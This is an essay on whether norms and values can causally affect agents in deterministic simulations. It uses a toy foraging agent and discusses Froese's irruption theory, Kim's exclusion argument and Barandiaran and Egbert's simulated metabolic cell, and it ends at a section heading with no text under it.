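# Can norms make a causal difference to an agent in a deterministic simulation?

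## The question, and a small deterministic agent to test it on

A deterministic simulation is a computer program in which the present state and a fixed rule determine every later state. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies life by building simple versions of it, use such programs to model agents that look for food or avoid damage. They usually describe these agents in normative language, saying that a simulated cell does well or badly, or that a simulated animal succeeds or fails. A norm is a standard by which behaviour counts as right or wrong, or as success or failure. A value is what makes one situation better or worse for the agent itself. But if the state and the rule fix everything the agent does, it is hard to see what effect a norm or a value could have. People disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by the question.

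### States, rules and seeds

Write x(t) for the complete state of the program at step t, meaning every number that the program carries over from one step to the next. Write F for the rule. The whole simulation is then the repeated application of

x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

F gives exactly one output for each input, so a starting state x(0) leads to one x(1), one x(2) and so on. If two runs of the same program differ, either they began in different states or outside input, such as a keystroke, affected at least one of them.

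A simulation that uses random numbers is usually still deterministic, because ordinary software gets them from a pseudo-random generator, which is itself a fixed rule. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a starting number, or seed, of 7, it always produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. Serious generators use far larger numbers and pass statistical tests that this one would fail, but they work on the same principle. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, gave a simulated cell two ways of moving. One copies the bacterium *E. coli*: the cell runs in a straight line, then tumbles and takes a new heading at random. The other contains no randomness, and the cell always heads straight up the food gradient. If x(t) includes the generator's current number, the tumbling cell obeys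 x(t+1) = F(x(t)) as strictly as the gradient-climber does. To fall outside the definition, a program has to draw on something outside itself, such as a device that measures thermal noise.

### Doing and happening

Norms are relevant because some behaviour can go wrong. In *Irruption Theory*, the cognitive scientist Tom Froese (2023) compares an animal that cannot find water with a river that runs dry. The animal has failed at something, but the river has not. Arguably the failure is the animal's own and not just an observer's judgement, because its body starts to malfunction and things go badly from its own point of view. Froese uses the biologist Stuart Kauffman's terms for this difference. An action is a "doing", a movement that an agent makes for a reason, whereas the river's drying up is a mere "happening".

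Barandiaran and Egbert make the same distinction. We can say that a bacterium failed to move up a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet failed to follow its orbit. Running home to get out of a storm is an action, while being pushed along by the wind is not, even if the body follows the same path.

Barandiaran and Egbert point out that the norms for artificial systems have so far come from a designer, a user or an onlooker. A coffee machine, for example, is broken relative to what somebody wants from it, and might be good for another purpose. They call such norms derived, and contrast them with norms that arise from a system's own organisation, as they think an organism's do. The question is which kind a simulated agent has. Barandiaran and Egbert also cite David Hume's point that we can't conclude how a thing ought to operate from statements about how it does operate.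 A deterministic simulation illustrates this well, since the complete record of a run is a list of statements about how the thing did operate.

### The forager

A very small agent is enough to make the disagreement concrete. The forager lives on a line of cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and upwards, with an endless supply of food at cell 0. It leaves the food with energy 10. Its behaviour depends on a threshold θ (theta), a whole number from 0 to 9 that stays the same throughout a run. At each step the program does the following:

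1. If energy is above θ, move the forager one cell away from the food. If energy is θ or less, move it one cell back.
2. Subtract 1 from its energy.
3. If energy is now 0, the forager is dead and nothing about it changes again.
4. If it is alive and at cell 0, it eats, and its energy goes back to 10.

The check for death comes before the meal, so a forager that reaches the food with energy 0 dies on top of it.

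A forager's θ determines whether it survives. It walks out 10 − θ steps, reaching cell 10 − θ with θ units of energy left. The walk back takes another 10 − θ units, so it would get home with θ − (10 − θ) = 2θ − 10, and it lives only if that number is above zero. With θ = 6 it arrives with 2 units to spare. With θ = 5 it arrives with exactly 0 and dies. With θ = 4 the result is −2, so its energy runs out two cells short of the food.

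| Step | θ = 6: cell | θ = 6: energy | θ = 4: cell | θ = 4: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2, eats, back to 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0, dead |

The two runs are identical up to step 4. Then the forager with θ = 6 turns round and repeats its eight-step loop for as long as the program runs. The forager with θ = 4 walks on. At step 5 it is at cell 5 with energy 5, and it can no longer survive, because the walk home would use up all its energy. But its energy is still above θ, so at step 6 it goes one cell further out. Most onlookers would want to say it has made a mistake.

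The forager's movement rule compares two numbers and picks a direction. It is a condition-action rule and contains no goal such as "stay alive". Modellers often do write goals into their agents. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) gives survival as a typical goal, with food, water and energy as subsidiary goals and a set of condition-action rules for deciding what to do. The word "dead" in line 3 only labels a state that the forager never leaves, and replacing it with "parked" would leave every number in the table the same.

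A norm may still be involved. A threshold of 6 suits the forager's circumstances better than a threshold of 4, which does not suit them at all, and the programmer may have chosen 6 for that reason. Or suppose that nobody chose, and ten foragers set out with thresholds from 0 to 9. At step 10 the six with thresholds of 5 or less all die, and the only thresholds left are those that bring a forager home alive. The table does not settle whether this fit between threshold and survival amounts to a norm at work in the forager or is simply a fact about which thresholds lead to which outcomes.

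Anyone who thinks that norms come from self-maintenance may fairly object that the forager maintains nothing and so was never a candidate for having them. Viability is the range of conditions within which a system keeps itself in existence. Modellers since the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby have pictured it as a region whose boundary certain essential variables, such as temperature or food level, must not cross. The forager has one such variable, energy, and its boundary is at 0 because line 3 sets it there, not because a simulated metabolism breaks down at that point. The modeller Randall Beer, whom Barandiaran and Egbert quote, concedes that separating an animal's behaviour from its viability limits in this way is somewhat artificial, though he accepts it for studying behaviour.

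### Three things the question may mean

Somebody who claims that the norm "stay alive" affects what the forager does may mean that the norm itself is a cause, in addition to the energy level and the threshold. Froese raises this possibility when he asks how an agent's motivations "as such" can make a difference to its behaviour. "As such" means that a goal, value or reason is considered in its own right, and not as the physical state that realises it.

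A more modest claim is that something inside the agent responds to the standard, and that this response is the cause. In the forager, the only candidate is the comparison of energy with θ, which turns the forager round in time if θ is well set. In people, it would be whatever psychology makes them notice and follow norms. *Human and nonhuman norms* warns against defining social norms by that psychology. Researchers who disagree about what causes people to queue all agree that queueing is a norm, so the behavioural pattern and the mechanism behind it need separate accounts. When a dominant chimpanzee breaks up a fight between two subordinates, most researchers would want to know the mechanism before calling it norm enforcement, and they don't agree on what the mechanism is in humans.

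Or the claim may be only that an observer can judge the forager by the standard, and find that θ = 6 meets it and θ = 4 does not. This is true but establishes little. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that for any deterministic behaviour, there is some combination of goal and environment for which exactly that behaviour is the unique best one. The proof uses a goal that becomes impossible to reach as soon as the system departs from its actual behaviour. By that standard, the forager that starves two cells from home performs perfectly. So behaviour alone cannot single out "stay alive" as the forager's norm, and an observer who prefers it to a goal constructed to fit the behaviour needs some further reason.

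Researchers disagree about whether the agent's internals could supply that reason. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the prevailing view as holding that an agent's internals can encode identifiable goals, and argues against it that nobody can probe for goals directly. The forager offers some support to both sides. Its threshold is a definite number that can be found in the program, but the program includes no note that the number is *for* staying alive.

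### Supervenience, closure and prediction

One kind of fact supervenes on another when facts of the first kind cannot differ unless facts of the second kind differ too. Whether the forager can still get home supervenes on its cell and its energy. It can get home exactly when its energy is greater than its cell number, so two foragers in the same cell with the same energy cannot differ in this respect. Two foragers that can both get home may still differ in cell and energy, since one could be at cell 3 with energy 7 and the other at cell 1 with energy 9.

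It is less clear that the forager's *norms* supervene on its state. Two people could write identical copies of the θ = 4 program, one because she wanted a forager that survives but set the threshold wrong, the other because he was teaching a class and wanted to demonstrate starvation. The foragers' states would match at every step, but by their designers' standards the first program is broken and the second works. If norms depend on designers, they supervene on something wider than the forager. The same is true if norms depend on an organism's history of selection, as they do in the philosopher Ruth Millikan's evolutionary account, which Barandiaran and Egbert describe as the mainstream one.

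Causal closure is the claim that every event in a domain has a complete cause, or a fixed chance, within that domain. The forager's world is closed because its cell, its energy, θ and the four lines of the program fully determine each next state. A world can also be closed without being deterministic, for example if atoms decay with fixed chances and nothing else interferes. Froese treats determinism and the causal closure of material processes as the same assumption, but the difference will matter for whether indeterminism could give norms a role.

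The worry is sharpest when supervenience and closure are combined. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami borrow an example in which Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, and also because a complex neural process triggered his climbing. If the neural process was enough, his wanting to climb seems to have contributed nothing. Philosophers have developed this thought into the exclusion argument. Froese and colleagues hold that, under assumptions like supervenience and closure, talk of ends can at best be a heuristic tool.

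But explaining an outcome is different from predicting it. Anybody with x(0) and F can work out that the θ = 4 forager will have energy 0 at step 10, without any idea of hunger, danger or success. That calculation may not explain the death. The ten successive states show that it happened. The formula 2θ − 10 also shows that every threshold up to 5 would have ended the same way, and how much higher this one needed to be. It is also possible to explain something without being able to predict it. Somebody who does not know the seed cannot predict which way a tumbling cell will turn next, but may understand why such cells tend to end up near food. So even though F predicts everything, it may not be the only thing worth citing in an explanation. It remains open whether a better explanation would cite the norm or only θ.

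There are four positions on cases like this one. Froese and colleagues hold that in a fully deterministic system a norm as such can have no effect, because the underlying processes already produce everything that happens. Barandiaran and Egbert hold that norms belong to the dynamics of systems that keep themselves going. Their view is close to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that grounds mind in the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. A third view, with roots in the biologist Humberto Maturana's purpose-free account of life, places norms in an observer's description of behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) supports it by arguing that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed nearly always depends on an arbitrary reference point. Finally, some philosophers understand causes as difference-makers, factors whose presence or absence determines whether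 an effect occurs. They argue that norms can make a difference even if everything is determined, much as resetting θ from 4 to 6 changes whether the forager lives.

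## The argument that norms do no work in a deterministic simulation

If life and mind are just physically deterministic phenomena, Froese and Taguchi (2019) argue in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, then meaning has no role of its own to play in them. Froese later built irruption theory on this thought, and with Karelin and Ikegami he turned it into a test for theories of behaviour. All of them write mostly about living beings. Applied to a program like the forager, their reasoning comes to this:

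1. The complete state x(t) and the rule F fix the next state x(t+1).
2. F operates on numbers. No norm appears in it as a norm.
3. So if we delete every normative word from the program and from our description of it, the run stays the same, number for number.
4. Something whose absence makes no difference to what happens does no causal work.
5. So norms as such do no causal work in the simulation.

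Step 3 extends the earlier replacement of "dead" with "parked" to the whole program. For the forager with θ = 4, energy becomes "the counter", the food "the origin", eating "a reset" and death "a halt". The program now moves a marker along a line of cells until the counter runs out at step 10, with the marker in cell 2. Nobody who read only this version would think that anything had gone wrong, even though it is the same program in which a forager starves two cells from its food.

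Froese makes this complaint about existing models by researchers sympathetic to the enactive approach. Some of them put labels such as "value" and "adaptive region" on their system diagrams, but he thinks the models still contain nothing except mere happenings. Enactive theorists originally defined adaptivity as active monitoring, in which an organism detects which of its tendencies threaten its survival and compensates for them. But models built from artificial chemistry, or from grids of cells that update by a simple local rule, behave adaptively without any such monitoring. Froese suspects that this is why some enactive researchers moved from simulations to human–computer interfaces, where a living person is part of the experiment.

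He assumes that simulated agents have values and motivations and asks only what these could do, and Froese and Taguchi limit their question in the same way. This makes the argument harder to avoid. A modeller could strengthen the case that the forager has norms by giving it a simulated metabolism, but F would still determine every step.

For living beings, Froese and Taguchi start by rejecting the argument's conclusion. We seem to know from our own case that our reasons affect what we do, so they look for a concept of nature that isn't fully deterministic. They told a reviewer that the failure of existing theories motivates this step but does not prove it. One could instead accept that meaning is powerless, but they consider that too much to give up. This choice doesn't arise for a simulation, because it is deterministic by definition and nobody can cite the experience of being the forager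 as evidence against the conclusion.

### Deleting a label and removing a property

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because step 3 is about words and step 4 is about the things those words stand for. In the same way, peeling the label off a bottle of poison does not make it safe to drink.

Suppose the norm is that the forager should turn back while it can still get home. Whether it meets this norm supervenes on its cell, its energy, its threshold and the rule. We can stop using the word "should" without changing the run, but we can't remove the fact that the forager with θ = 6 turns back in time unless we change something like θ, and with θ = 4 the forager dies.

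The argument no longer has this gap if the norm comes from a designer. The two people who wrote identical programs with θ = 4 held them to different norms, and the runs were the same, so we can swap the norm itself, not just the word for it, without changing any number in the run. A designer's wishes may have affected which threshold she typed in, but that happened before step 0.

Froese argues that even norms that supervene on the state make no causal difference as norms. Changing θ from 6 to 4 changes the run, but the number causes the change. If we identify a motivation with some property of the material system, that property has the effect, and whatever made it a motivation adds nothing. Froese and colleagues make the same point about dynamical constraints, the features of a system's organisation that limit which states can follow which. If constraints are enough to get Sid up his hill,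 he would get there even without the conditions that distinguish a goal from any other constraint. They conclude that a theory which identifies the role of goals with a concrete physiological cause is one step away from eliminating goals.

That conclusion is open to doubt. Identifying water with H₂O did not show that water does nothing or does not exist. Likewise, if the forager's norm is a certain relation between energy, distance and threshold, then the norm does whatever that relation does. Defenders of Froese's argument can reply that the same relation holds between the counter, the cell number and the threshold in the relabelled program, where nobody would see a norm. On their view, the identification preserves the norm's effects but loses what makes it a norm. The disagreement depends largely on the phrase "as such", which Froese and Taguchi explain as "on its own terms". People who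 accept the identity will think it is too strict to require that norms make a difference on their own terms.

### Nature++, Nature== and Nature--

Froese and Taguchi distinguish three ways to find a place for the mind in nature and name them in the style of programming operators.

Nature++ theories add mental representations between the agent and its environment, so that the agent acts on an internal stand-in for food or danger. We could do this to the forager by giving it a memory slot called GOAL. A new line in the program sets the threshold to 6 when the slot contains 1, which stands for "stay alive", and to 4 when it contains 0, which stands for "explore". The slot's value now determines whether the forager survives. But F's output depends only on whether the slot contains 1 or 0, not on what the digit stands for. If the programmer had decided that 1 stands for "explore", the forager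 with a 1 in its slot would still have turned home at the same step. Froese objects to representational theories because they assign the motivation's causal role to a process inside the agent, and that process has the same effects whatever it means.

One view identifies the mind with the dynamics of brain, body and world, and adds nothing further. Froese and Taguchi place much of their own enactive tradition here. They agree that things matter to living beings because their existence is precarious, meaning that it would end if their own activity did not maintain it, but they disagree with that tradition about what this mattering could do. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher give an enactive definition of value as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of such a self-sustaining process. They reject the idea of a value module in the brain and treat value as a constraint on everything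 the organism does. Froese replies that this only replaces a local property with a global one, because value is still an aspect of the material system, which is still doing everything.

Froese and Taguchi therefore propose Nature--, which takes away the assumption that objective facts about a living being completely determine what it does next. They think the facts never do, and that this leaves room for subjective norms to affect its behaviour. On their view, a scientist can treat an animal as a state-determined system and get good results, but the approximation can never become a complete specification, no matter how good the instruments. They illustrate this with a version of the two-slit experiment from quantum physics, in which an organism has to pass through one of two identical slits in a wall. They predict that nobody could foresee its choice on a given trial, however simple the organism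 and however much we knew about it. We could always foresee the forager's choice, because whatever rule it used to break the tie, a second run from the same state would send it through the same slit.

One of the reviewers doubted that freedom from determination is necessary, suggesting that an agent might be unable to avoid acting as it does and still know why it acts that way. Froese and Taguchi answered that such an agent isn't really acting. They compared it to a swimmer carried along by the waves, who may understand perfectly well why she is moving. If all movement were like that, they say, meaning could make no difference to it.

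The comparison is less convincing for the forager than for the swimmer. A wave moves the swimmer whatever she intends, whereas the forager turns round when it does because of its own threshold. Froese and Taguchi would presumably reply that earlier states, going back to x(0), fix this too, so the turn happens to the forager just as the wave happens to the swimmer. But this assumes that a movement fixed by earlier states cannot be the agent's own doing, which is what the reviewer questioned.

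### Kim's exclusion argument

Anyone who rejects the identity, and says that the norm is something other than the state, meets a different difficulty. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim set it out for mental causes in general, and Froese and colleagues cite his 2005 version. Take the forager with θ = 6. At step 4 it is in cell 4 with energy 6, and it then turns back. Suppose somebody says that it turned because it needed to get home. Kim's premises, applied to this case, are:

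1. **Distinctness.** The need is not the same thing as the state. Many states can involve the same need. Froese and colleagues have a similar example: a bacterium may treat several kinds of object as attractive, so being attractive isn't just the chemistry of glucose.
2. **Supervenience.** The need cannot differ unless the underlying state or the rule differs.
3. **Closure.** Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For the forager, an energy of 6, a threshold of 6 and the program are sufficient for the turn.
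4. **Exclusion.** If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination. An example is two stones that hit a window together, when either would have broken it.
5. **No overdetermination.** The need and the state are not like two stones. They don't arrive independently, because the need comes with the state.

It follows that the need did not cause the turn. Supervenience also rules out an indirect effect, in which the need brings about a further normative fact, such as the forager's being safe at step 8. The forager is safe at step 8 only because it is at cell 0 and still has energy when it gets there. Anything that makes it safe has to bring about a state of that kind, and the earlier numbers already do so.

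Philosophers who want to keep mental causes must reject one of the premises. Kim was willing to give up distinctness, and held that mental states keep their causal powers as far as they reduce to physical ones. Froese and colleagues want to keep distinctness, so they must reject another premise.

### The Participation Criterion

Froese and colleagues object that in biological theories of goals, the presence of a goal usually makes no observable difference. Their Participation Criterion therefore requires that end-directed behaviour be distinguishable by measurement, at least in principle, from behaviour without an end. They add that the measured difference must not rest on physiological factors that already have a sufficient explanation in their own terms.

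Froese and colleagues add this condition to answer Kim. His exclusion argument applies to a norm only where the norm's supposed effect already has a sufficient physical cause, so they look for an effect that lacks one. They look in the body's random fluctuations, which they think increase when an agent acts for an end.

They also say that a theory can avoid exclusion in this way even under Kim's closure, a strict assumption of physical causal completeness. This is hard to follow, because if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then so does every measurable difference, which leaves none for the norm to make. A theory that meets the criterion and the added condition seems instead to deny closure.

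Froese and colleagues state that a theory on which living systems are fully deterministic cannot satisfy the criterion. To see why, suppose we call the forager with θ = 6 end-directed and the one with θ = 4 not. They are in measurably different positions at step 5, one at cell 3 and the other at cell 5. But an energy of 6 is above 4 and not above 6, which fully explains the difference. The same is true of other pairs of runs, since they differ only if the state, the rule or the outside input differed somewhere, and that is a sufficient explanation.

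So we know before running any experiment on the forager that it could not show, by this criterion, that the forager's norms make a causal difference. The same problem arises in theories that have nothing to do with computers, and Froese and colleagues discuss two. Rod Swenson, a theorist in ecological psychology, holds that organised flows of energy take whichever available path produces entropy fastest, and that this tendency is the basis of striving in living things. Froese and colleagues object that the same tendency is present in the rolling patterns that form in a heated layer of fluid. Besides, an organism that always dissipated its energy as fast as it could would be dying. Since Swenson identifies the goal with entropy production, in their view the goal makes no causal difference of its own.

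Terrence Deacon's "autogen" is a hypothetical chemical system with two linked processes. In one, molecules help to produce one another, and the other assembles a shell around them. Each process supplies conditions the other needs and stops the other from running to exhaustion, so the system tends towards an enclosed, inactive state from which it can start again. Deacon calls this tendency teleological, or goal-directed. Froese and colleagues reply that the chemistry specifies everything the autogen does, whether or not we call it teleological.

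Deacon also thinks that a good model should contain no unknown or undescribed processes. Froese and colleagues disagree, because in their view a model of goals needs a source of uncertainty that the model does not explain. Modellers ordinarily count it as a success when they can account for everything a system does, but under this criterion a complete deterministic account guarantees failure. A critic can fairly say that the criterion defines an effect of a norm in a way that excludes deterministic systems, rather than testing whether norms have effects in them. The argument for that definition is still the claim that a norm can make no difference where there is a sufficient physical cause.

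### Order parameters and downward causation

Many theorists hope to find a causal role for norms at a higher level. An order parameter is a variable summarising the collective behaviour of many parts, as the average direction of a flock summarises the directions of its birds. Evan Thompson and Francisco Varela, who helped to found the enactive approach, compare consciousness to an order parameter that mediates relations among neurons. They also appeal to downward causation, the influence of a whole on its parts. On such a view, a norm might be a large-scale pattern that influences small-scale processes.

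Froese objects, first, that an order parameter may only be a short way of describing what the parts are doing, and anyone who says it has causal effects of its own has to show that. Second, even if it does have such effects, the same problem arises one level up, because we can now ask how the motivation as such affects the order parameter. Froese and colleagues add that calling the order parameter meaningful doesn't help, since it would organise the dynamics equally well if it meant nothing.

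A group of foragers shows why the higher level changes so little. Suppose several foragers set out at different times, and each turns back when the *average* energy of the group is at θ or below. A forager with plenty of energy may now turn back because the others are running low. Although a collective property now governs what each forager does, and we might call this concern for the group, F only averages the foragers' energy levels and compares the result with θ as before. So if a single forager's need made no causal difference beyond that made by its energy level, the group's need makes none beyond that made by the average.

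This defeats the attempt to rescue norms *as such* by appealing to a higher level, but it does not show that the average has no causal effects. Froese allows, at least for the sake of argument, that an order parameter might have effects, but he denies that they would be the effects of a norm.

### Determinism and closure are different premises

Kim's argument uses closure and says nothing about determinism. The two can come apart in both directions, as some variants of the forager show.

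| | The forager's world is closed | The forager's world is not closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything is deterministic** | The forager as defined | A second deterministic program sometimes reverses the forager's direction, and we count only the forager's own numbers and rule as its world |
| **Not everything is deterministic** | A device that measures thermal noise reverses the forager's direction with a fixed chance of 1 in 10 | The same device, but the chance shifts with something outside the forager's numbers and rule |

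Nobody can predict the path of the forager with a fixed chance of reversal, even with complete knowledge of its state. But when its energy is at or below θ, its state and the rule fix the chance that it moves towards the food at exactly 9 in 10. Deleting the word "food" does not change that chance, and a distinct norm would add nothing to it. Kim's exclusion premise has to cover whatever fixes an event's chance, as well as sufficient causes, but the rest of the argument stays the same. If the argument shows that norms do nothing in the original forager, it also shows that they do nothing in this one.

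In the variant with two programs, by contrast, everything is deterministic, but the forager's own numbers and rule don't account for every move it makes, because the other program interferes. So a deterministic simulation can have parts that aren't closed. The simulation as a whole is still closed if it receives no outside input, because x(t) covers every part of the program. The interfering program wouldn't satisfy Froese even if its programmer called it "the norm", since it would be one more mechanism.

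This affects how much support Froese can draw from physics. He points out that quantum physics has undermined the idea of a clockwork universe, and Froese and colleagues add that on some interpretations even the previous state of the entire universe does not determine the result of a measurement. That counts against determinism but not against closure, because quantum theory still assigns definite probabilities to the results. Froese and colleagues also suggest that an agent's ends alter the size of the fluctuations, which is a much stronger claim than that nature contains some chance. It would put living things in the bottom right of the table.

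None of this shows that the original forager's norms have effects, because its world is closed whatever is true of physics. Anyone who thinks they do must reject another premise. They could reject distinctness and say that the norm is part of the dynamics, or reject exclusion and say that an event with a sufficient cause at one level can have a further cause at another.

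## The view that norms belong to the dynamics of self-maintaining systems

One can answer Kim by rejecting distinctness and saying that a norm is part of how a system keeps itself going. A bacterium survives only because it takes in food, replaces its parts and repairs its membrane. Some of what happens to it helps with this and some doesn't, whether or not anyone observes it, so things can go better or worse for the bacterium itself. Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, describes this as the standard enactive account, in which the basic norm is the self-maintenance of life.

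Barandiaran and Egbert trace the idea to Kant, who they think avoided Hume's problem of deriving "ought" from "is" by asking what has to happen for a thing to exist. The philosopher Hans Jonas applied this to metabolism. An organism, unlike a stone, has to keep acting to stay in existence, so there is always something it needs to do. Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of medicine, added a distinction between establishing norms and following them. If a starving animal walks away from food, its metabolism has established a norm that its behaviour fails to follow.

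### Autopoiesis and adaptivity

Norms were not part of the enactive approach at first. In the early 1970s Maturana and Varela defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-production: an organism is a network of processes that continually produces its own components. They called such systems purposeless machines and attributed all talk of purposes to the observer. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) recounts how Varela later changed his mind. In a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, published posthumously, he held that life has an intrinsic teleology, or directedness towards ends.

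Autopoiesis alone is a poor basis for norms because a system either produces itself or does not. A well-fed cell and a starving one are both alive, so the definition gives no way to rank them. According to *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account*, Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced adaptivity in 2005 partly because the mechanistic description of a cell had no obvious place for conditions that threatened it. Adaptivity is the active monitoring of threats described earlier. Di Paolo's definition requires it only when a system is close enough to the boundary of viability, where the system must slow or reverse the tendencies that would take it across. García-Valdecasas reports that Di Paolo wanted to reach such notions in purely descriptive terms, without assuming purposes at the start.

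Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde made norms part of a definition of agency in 2009. An agent, they proposed, is a self-maintaining organisation that regulates its dealings with its environment according to norms that its own conditions of viability establish. This involves three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity.
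- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system itself modulates its exchanges with the environment, and does not merely undergo them.
- **Normativity:** it does this in a way that can succeed or fail by its own norms.

The forager with θ = 6 gets home alive but does not satisfy the definition, since nothing it does produces or repairs the forager.

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio describe self-maintenance in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as blood vessels channel blood. The heart pumps the blood that the vessels need, and some of those vessels supply the heart's own muscle. When a system's constraints maintain one another like this, Moreno and Mossio call it closure of constraints. Closure allows an unusual kind of explanation, in which an activity helps explain why the system that performs it still exists. For example, pumping blood can help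 explain an animal's continued existence because it helps maintain the conditions the animal needs. García-Valdecasas objects that closure does not identify who benefits from this activity, and he thinks that a norm needs a beneficiary.

### A cell that can starve

Barandiaran and Egbert complain that earlier models do not combine metabolism with behaviour. In some, the modeller sets the limits of survival by hand and studies how an agent stays within them. Line 3 of the forager's program sets a limit in this way, at energy 0. In others, the limits emerge from a simulated metabolism, but the system does not behave. Barandiaran and Egbert's own simulated cell has a metabolism and can also move.

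The metabolism has two kinds of ingredient. A stands for all the chemicals that make up the cell's working network, lumped together, and F stands for food. Two units of A and one of F can turn into three of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily decays into waste. Square brackets denote concentrations, so the amount of A changes at the rate

d[A]/dt = −(k_b/6)[A]³ + (k_f/2)[F][A]² − k_d[A].

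The three terms represent the backward reaction, the forward reaction and decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b to 0.45 and the other two constants to 1, which gives

d[A]/dt = −0.075[A]³ + 0.5[F][A]² − [A].

Suppose the food level stays at 1.4. A cell with [A] = 1 changes at a rate of −0.075 + 0.7 − 1 = −0.375, so it shrinks until nothing is left. A cell with [A] = 3 changes at a rate of +1.275 and grows until [A] reaches 7.57, where production and loss balance. The threshold between shrinking and growing is at about [A] = 1.76. If the food level stays below about 1.1, production can't keep up with decay at any value of [A], and every cell eventually dies. Both 1.76 and 1.1 follow from the reactions and their constants, and nobody typed either number into the program as a limit on survival.

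The cell moves through a landscape where food is most plentiful at one point. In the version without randomness, the food level at distance x from that point is [F] = 2e^(−x²), and the cell approaches the point at the rate dx/dt = −0.1x. The food level around the cell therefore rises at the rate 0.2[F] ln(2/[F]).

With example values in these equations, a cell with [A] = 5 at a food level of 1.0 will die if it stays where it is. If it climbs toward more food, [A] falls to about 4.4 by the time the cell reaches enough food to recover. Another cell with [A] = 5 starts at a food level of 0.5. It also climbs toward more food the whole way, but [A] drops too fast, and the cell soon has too little metabolism left to recover even at the richest spot.

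Barandiaran and Egbert name the regions that such cases fall into:

| Region | The cell's prospects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Viable | It survives if the food level stays as it is | [F] = 1.4, [A] = 3 |
| Precarious | It dies if the food level stays as it is, but a change could save it | [F] = 1.0, [A] = 5 |
| Terminal | It is still alive, but no change it could undergo would save it | Very low [A] |
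| Adaptive | The part of the precarious region from which the cell's movement can save it | [F] = 1.0, [A] = 5, climbing |
| Futile | The part of the precarious region from which its movement cannot save it | [F] = 0.5, [A] = 5, climbing |

The terminal region depends on limits inside the cell, such as how fast food can pass through its membrane. The futile region also depends on where the food is and how fast the cell can move.

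### Measuring whether behaviour follows the norm

For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert find the smallest steady increase in food that would get the cell into the viable region before it is too late. They call the map of these increases the normative field. A cell with plenty of A needs only a small increase because it has time, while a cell short of both A and F needs a large one. The normative field therefore makes the norm a matter of degree, which a boundary between life and death cannot do by itself.

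In their definition, behaviour follows the norm if its effect on the cell's position in this map correlates positively with the normative field. A negative correlation means the cell is acting against the norm, and no correlation means its behaviour is neutral, though the cell may die as a result. Following the norm doesn't guarantee survival. The cell that starts at a food level of 0.5 moves in the required direction, but too slowly to survive. In separate work on malfunction, Barandiaran calls this kind of operation "subfunctional" and reserves "malfunctional" for operations that don't correlate positively with the field. The forager with θ = 4 looks malfunctional in this sense when it takes its extra step away from the food.

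The tumbling version of the cell makes mistakes of its own. Every hundredth of a time unit, it compares the present food level with the previous one, with a small random error added. It keeps running if the result indicates a rise and otherwise tumbles. Barandiaran and Egbert show typical runs of 500 steps for three cells that start at different distances from the food. One dies despite moving towards the food near the end. Another starts in the precarious region, turns away from the food for a while, becomes viable, returns to the precarious region and finally recovers. The third also survives. Barandiaran and Egbert report no correlation coefficients or survival rates, so these runs illustrate the definition but do not measure how well tumbling cells follow their norms.

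In the version without randomness, climbing lets a cell survive from more starting points. This is the main result, and it shows that behaviour can make up for a failing metabolism, but not that the norm produces the behaviour.

### Why the cell is blind to its own norm

Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual" because nothing in the cell's current state specifies them. The normative field concerns what would happen to the cell under various conditions, and what it would have to do to avoid dying. They write that the cell's organisation is the source of the norm, but that it makes no sense to say the norm itself has a causal effect.

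So the best-known simulation on the enactive side of the debate does not contradict Froese's conclusion, though the reasons differ. Froese thinks that determinism prevents a norm from making a causal difference. For Barandiaran and Egbert, a norm is not the kind of thing that can be a mechanism, and this would be just as true of a cell whose tumbles depended on real thermal noise.

A further problem, specific to their model, is that the equation for the cell's movement, dx/dt = −0.1x, does not contain [A]. A cell about to die therefore climbs exactly as a healthy one would from the same place. If we changed the metabolism so that high food levels were poisonous, the cell's norm would change, but the cell would still climb towards the poison. Barandiaran and Egbert accept that a system like this follows its norms blindly. It does well because more food always happens to be good for it.

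Their remedy is to let the metabolism affect the movement. A cell might tumble whenever [A] is falling and run whenever [A] is rising. Such a cell would tend to leave the poison, because its movement would respond to the same process that determines whether it lives. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo have modelled bacteria that steer by their metabolism, and Barandiaran and Egbert cite experiments in which many real species do so. This is a substantial improvement, because the process that establishes the norm now affects behaviour. Whether the norm itself affects behaviour depends on whether we identify it with that process.

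Barandiaran and Egbert also grant that the model may fail the other two conditions of agency, since a single reaction that makes more of its own ingredients is hardly an individual, and the environment completely determines the gradient-climber's movement. García-Valdecasas raises a related objection to the whole approach. He argues that non-living chemical systems that catalyse their own production fit the definition of autopoiesis, but he sees nothing teleological about them.

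### Protocells and gliders

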